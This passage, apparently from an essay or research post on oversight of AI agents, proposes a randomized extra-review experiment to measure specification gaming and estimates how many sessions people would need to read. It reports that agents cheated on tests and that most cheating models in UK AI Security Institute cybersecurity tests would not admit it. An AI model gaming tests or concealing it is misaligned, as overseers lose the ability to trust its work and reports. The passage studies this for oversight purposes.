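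Asking agents whether they cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The agents in Ghosh's experiment disclosed their special cases when asked for a report, but Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models that cheated in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests would not admit it.

A company could get much better evidence by assigning an extra reviewer to a random half of its agents' tasks. People would read a random sample of sessions from each half, including sessions that no checker had flagged, and sort any gaming by form without knowing which sessions had the reviewer. The main obstacle is the amount of reading. If severe gaming occurs in 2% of sessions and the reviewer halves it, people would need to read about 2,300 sessions from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting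 a shift between two forms of gaming would usually take even more sessions, because each form is rarer than the total.
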